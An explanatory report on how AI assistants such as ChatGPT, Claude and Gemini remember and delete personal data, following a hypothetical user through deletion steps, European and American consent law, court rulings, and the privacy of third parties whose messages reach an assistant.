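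OpenAI and Meta both treat Europeans differently. OpenAI's personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Proton, which sells privacy products, reports that Meta's change also left out the EU, the UK and South Korea. Stricter law is the most likely reason for these regional differences. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a rollout in which OpenAI asks users to opt in before it personalizes ads, but the article gives no region or date.

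### One deletion, step by step

Suppose Ana uses ChatGPT and wants it to forget her blood pressure. Under OpenAI's October 2026 instructions, she would have to take several steps:

1. Delete the chat about cold medicine. A saved memory that ChatGPT created from the chat can survive this.
2. Delete the saved memory. ChatGPT then stops using it, but OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days.
3. Delete the detail from the memory summary. The option "Don't mention this again" is weaker, because it reduces references to the detail without removing its source.
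4. Delete the detail from everywhere else it appears, such as other chats, uploaded files and connected email.

The chat in which ChatGPT drafted the letter to Ana's landlord is one of those other places. She might delete the original question, the memory and the summary, but leave the draft that made her want to delete them.

OpenAI warns that the summary can take a while to update, but gives no fixed time. If she instead turns off ChatGPT's access to chat history, OpenAI schedules what it learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days. In a test by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT still returned some facts 48 hours after they had deleted everything. Some of those facts may have been data that OpenAI's terms allowed it to keep a little longer.

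Deleting a chat in Claude doesn't delete the memory entries it produced, so Ana would have to delete those separately. Deleting a chat in Gemini stops Gemini from using it for personalization, but if a human reviewer has already seen the chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from her account. Meta warns in help text from about mid-2025 that Meta AI may still mention a deleted detail if the user has recently chatted about it.

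Ana may also have moved the detail to another company. In March 2026, Google launched a tool that brings memories from other assistants into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a demonstration of the tool in which a user pastes in a log that another assistant compiled from months of remarks. Deleting the entry at the first company wouldn't affect the copy at the second.

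A court can override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would normally have erased, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep preserving new output ended that September. The users whose chats it kept were not parties to the case, and most had no connection to it.

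### What European law requires

Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. These conditions resemble the moral ones that philosophers set for consent, but a company has to be able to prove that it met them.

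Article 7 also requires the company to present its request in plain language, separately from other matters, and to make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. Consent is less likely to count as freely given if the company requires people to accept unnecessary processing to use a service. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful, so Ana couldn't later object that her landlord had learned of her condition while her consent was in effect.

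Consent is only one of six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. A company can also rely on a contract with the user, a legal obligation or its own "legitimate interests", among others. For legitimate interests, the company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's rights don't outweigh it. This weighing takes into account what the person could reasonably expect, which brings the test fairly close to contextual integrity.

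Google names different legal bases for different uses of personal data. It answers users' requests under its contract with them, improves its models under legitimate interests, and relies on consent for Memory. It also cites legitimate interests for using past conversations to give more relevant answers, which sounds much like Memory. The difference matters to Ana because she can withdraw consent at any time, but if she objects to a use based on legitimate interests, Google can argue for continuing it.

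Google's reliance on consent also fits poorly with its announcement that the memory setting "is on by default" in Britain, where the law defines consent as the GDPR does. Leaving a setting untouched isn't the affirmative action that definition requires. Google may ask for agreement elsewhere, such as when a person first opens the updated app. If it doesn't, users who never touched the setting haven't consented in the legal sense.

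A contract with the user is a weak alternative to consent as a legal basis for memory. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a contract covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and that personalized advertising on Facebook didn't qualify. An assistant can answer questions without remembering earlier ones, so most memory would probably fail the same test. A contract is a stronger basis for memory in an AAC app that a person buys because it learns his way of speaking.

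Article 9 gives stricter protection to special categories of data, such as health data. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but an ordinary contract and legitimate interests are not. In 2024, the Court of Justice held that the details people enter when ordering pharmacy medicines online are health data, even when the medicine needs no prescription. Ana's question is surely health data too, because it names her condition.

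If so, a provider needs her explicit consent to store the answer to her question, and a memory setting merely being on isn't explicit consent. A strict reading of Article 9 might require explicit consent even to answer her. Few people would want an extra screen before every question about a cough, but one clear question before the assistant keeps a health detail, as Claude asks, is a much smaller burden.

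### Access, correction, erasure and objection

People in Europe have rights over their data whichever basis a company uses. They can ask for a copy (Article 15), correct mistakes (Article 16), have data erased in certain circumstances (Article 17) and object to some uses (Article 21). Companies normally have a month to respond.

Memory makes these rights easier to exercise in one respect. Loomba and Leong point out that companies usually keep saved information in storage they can search, like a customer database, rather than in a model's parameters. They also treat wrong inferences as an accuracy problem under the GDPR, so the user in their gluten example could demand a correction.

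Ana can demand erasure if she withdraws her consent and the company has no other basis for keeping the data, but the company may keep what it needs for legal claims or to comply with a legal obligation. If she objects to direct marketing, the company has to stop, but it can continue other uses based on legitimate interests despite her objection if it shows compelling grounds.

All these rights apply after the fact and to the data as a whole. Ana can have an entry corrected or erased, but these articles give her no right to a warning before it appears in a letter.

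### The American approach

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead people, so a provider that breaks its own published promises risks FTC action. About twenty states have broad privacy laws, which mostly let companies collect data after giving notice and let people opt out of certain uses.

Under California's definition of consent, which closely follows the European one, accepting general terms of use isn't enough. But California requires consent in far fewer situations than Europe does. A company can usually store a user's chats and personalize replies as long as it has told her. Californians can see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale. Loomba and Leong note that California also counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to profile someone.

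Christakis found that all five providers promise not to sell personal data. That promise protects users less than they may think when the company shows the ads itself, because it can use their data to target ads without selling it. California's opt-out for targeted advertising mainly covers data that moves between different businesses, so it probably doesn't apply to ads in ChatGPT that are based on ChatGPT's own memory.

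Health data gets more protection in some states. Virginia and Colorado require consent before a company processes data about a diagnosis, while California lets people limit how a company uses sensitive information. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs, and lets individuals sue. Under the Washington law, checking a medicine for Ana would need no separate consent, but storing her blood pressure readings for use in unrelated letters might.

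Recording laws are older and in some ways stricter. Federal law lets a person record a conversation if one participant agrees, and that participant can be the person recording. California and several other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree, and California lets people claim $5,000 for each violation. These laws suit an AI that listens to a live call or meeting, but they fit stored messages badly. Ana already has the texts her friend sent her, so an assistant that reads them later isn't intercepting anything.

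### Findings, narrower rulings and allegations

Few authorities have yet decided whether a chatbot's users validly consented. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, 5 million euros. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data by February 2023, when the authority first intervened, and that its privacy policy was inadequate. This was a basic failure, so the case gives little guidance on companies that do name a legal basis and defend it.

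In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany, refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis, partly because users could object. However, it was deciding an urgent application, and posts that anyone can read are very different from a private question about symptoms.

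American courts have mostly addressed the issue indirectly. In the *New York Times* case, a federal judge in January 2026 upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. In February 2026, another federal judge in New York ruled that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence were not legally privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' messages and disclose them to the authorities. Terms that hardly anybody reads therefore affected what the defendant could keep confidential, though the judge wasn't asked whether the defendant had consented to anything under privacy law.

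Other cases rest on allegations. In February 2025, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed that Google's customer-service AI had eavesdropped on people's calls to companies such as Verizon. The judge did not find that Google had used the calls for its own purposes, but considered it enough at that stage that Google was able to. A lawsuit filed in August 2025 accuses Otter.ai, which makes meeting-transcription software, of recording people who had no account and training its AI on what they said. Another, filed in November 2025, accuses Google of turning on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet without users' consent.

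The FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 into AI companions made by seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent. Among other things, it asked how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. The FTC uses this kind of inquiry to gather information, without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

### A separate place for health

Christakis proposes Sealed Mode, a clearly labeled place in an assistant for health and other highly sensitive subjects. The company wouldn't train on these conversations or use them for ads, would delete them quickly by default, and would restrict and log staff access. The assistant could still use information from one sealed conversation in later sealed ones, but nowhere else.

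This would handle Ana's case better than a disappearing chat. If she had asked about the cold medicine in the sealed area, the assistant could still warn her months later about another medicine, but it would have no health information to include in the letter. If she wanted her landlord to know, she could type it herself. Consent would also be more specific, because users could agree to memory for health questions without agreeing to it for everything.

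Christakis hasn't tested the idea with users. Ana would have to notice that her question belonged in the sealed area, or the software would have to detect this. Subjects also overlap, as Weinberg found when he tried to sort his own conversations.

### Friends, correspondents and recipients who never agreed

Under the GDPR, consent comes from the person the data is about. Ana can agree to the use of her own blood pressure readings, but she can't agree for the friend who emailed her about a divorce, however well the provider designs its consent screen.

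Companies process information about other people on grounds other than consent. Google's privacy page gives the example of summarizing an email from a named contact, and lists legitimate interests as the basis for using what the email reveals about others. Anthropic includes "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers. Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's policy now covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user. Gizmodo quotes the policy as referring to what "you or others" share.

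Legitimate interests may well cover an ordinary email about dinner, but they can't by themselves justify processing a friend's diagnosis, because Article 9 applies to the friend's data as much as to Ana's. Ana herself has no obligations under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal and household activities. According to the regulation's preamble, the exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the means for those activities, so the provider remains responsible.

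The friend has the same rights of access, erasure and objection as Ana, but she would struggle to use them even if she knew about Ana's assistant. The provider may hold the information only as a note in Ana's account about "a friend who is getting divorced", with no name to search for. If it found the note, giving the friend a copy could reveal what Ana had said in confidence, and under the GDPR one person's right to a copy must not harm the rights of others. California law protects the friend even less, because its right to deletion covers only what a business collected from the person making the request, and this information came from Ana.

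The problem grows when a user connects a message archive. On August 20, 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that can search, summarize and send texts from Apple's Messages app. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) reports that the plugin works in two of ChatGPT's desktop tools but not in regular chats, and that OpenAI added iCloud Mail and Calendar on October 27. The Mac's owner has to approve access to the messages but, as Sataua (2026) observes, nobody asks the other people in the conversations.

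End-to-end encryption doesn't help them, because Apple's encryption protects the friend's text only on its way to Ana. Once her Mac displays the text, the plugin passes it to ChatGPT at her request. The Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that people can't always tell whether someone they are texting has given a company's chatbot access to the conversation. The law firm Holland & Hart advises lawyers to approve each AI-drafted message individually and to avoid texts for highly sensitive matters, which leaves the people in the conversation to protect themselves.

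### An archive of 2,949 people

In a November 2026 experiment, *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) devised a game in which a player chats with two others under false names and has to tell which is a friend and which is imitating that friend. The researchers built an AI system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of his private messages. The system looked up relevant messages during the chat, and the researchers never trained a model on them.

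Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part. They chose the AI over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance in a study this small, so the results don't establish how convincing the system was. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 participants said they hadn't suspected it.

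Those 14 people resemble the recipient of an AI-drafted message. They thought they were talking to someone they knew, and they couldn't refuse the deception because they didn't know about it. An ethics board had approved it and the researchers explained it at the end, but Ana's landlord gets no explanation. If he answers by email and her inbox is connected, the assistant can use his reply too.

The archive contained messages from 2,949 people who hadn't explicitly agreed to its use, including former partners and friends who have since died. Wellyanto and colleagues removed names, which protected people but made the system worse at recalling useful information. They also planned to destroy the data when the study closed. They doubt the household exemption would cover a research project like theirs.

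They propose building consent controls into messaging platforms, because a platform can reach people an AI company can't. It could tell Ana's friend that Ana wants to connect their conversation to an assistant, and let the friend refuse or later withdraw permission for that conversation. The researchers regard notice as the minimum, and leave open whether the assistant should need the other person's agreement first or have access until that person objects.

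The August plugin shows one weakness of this plan. It reads a copy of the messages on the user's Mac, where the messaging service can't enforce a refusal. A platform also can't get permission from people who have died or changed their numbers. The plan doesn't cover a user who describes a friend's troubles in her own words. And a notice could be dangerous if, for example, it told an abusive partner that someone was showing his messages to an assistant.

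### The case for confiding about others

People have always talked about others without asking their permission. They tell friends about their marriages, write about colleagues in diaries, and describe their parents to therapists. Someone who wants to know whether her partner's texts are threatening can't reasonably ask for his consent first. If everyone mentioned had to consent, an assistant would be useless for many of the problems people most need advice on, and those with the most to hide could block the conversation.

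The Freedom of the Press Foundation adds that a contact could just as easily screenshot someone's messages and store them with any cloud provider. On this view, the Messages plugin is more a matter of trust between people than of technology.

These arguments refute the idea that Ana needs her friend's consent before asking for advice, but they give much less support to later uses of what she shares. Another friend who hears about the divorce will probably forget most of it, as Gaertner notes when comparing friends with memory logs. An assistant may keep the details, combine them with others, and bring them up while writing to somebody else, and the company may train on them. Ana can find out how to comfort her friend without any of this.

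Connecting a message history also differs from taking a screenshot in how much a person has to decide. A person who takes a screenshot picks out one exchange and usually knows why, but when she connects ten years of messages, she makes a single choice about thousands of people, most of whom she isn't thinking about.

A workable rule would therefore let users tell an assistant about other people but limit what the provider does with that information. The provider could use the friend's email to help Ana answer it, but would have to keep the contents out of memory, training and advertising unless the friend had agreed. The provider could follow this rule without contacting the friend. Ana's consent couldn't relax the rule, because the information it protects isn't about her.
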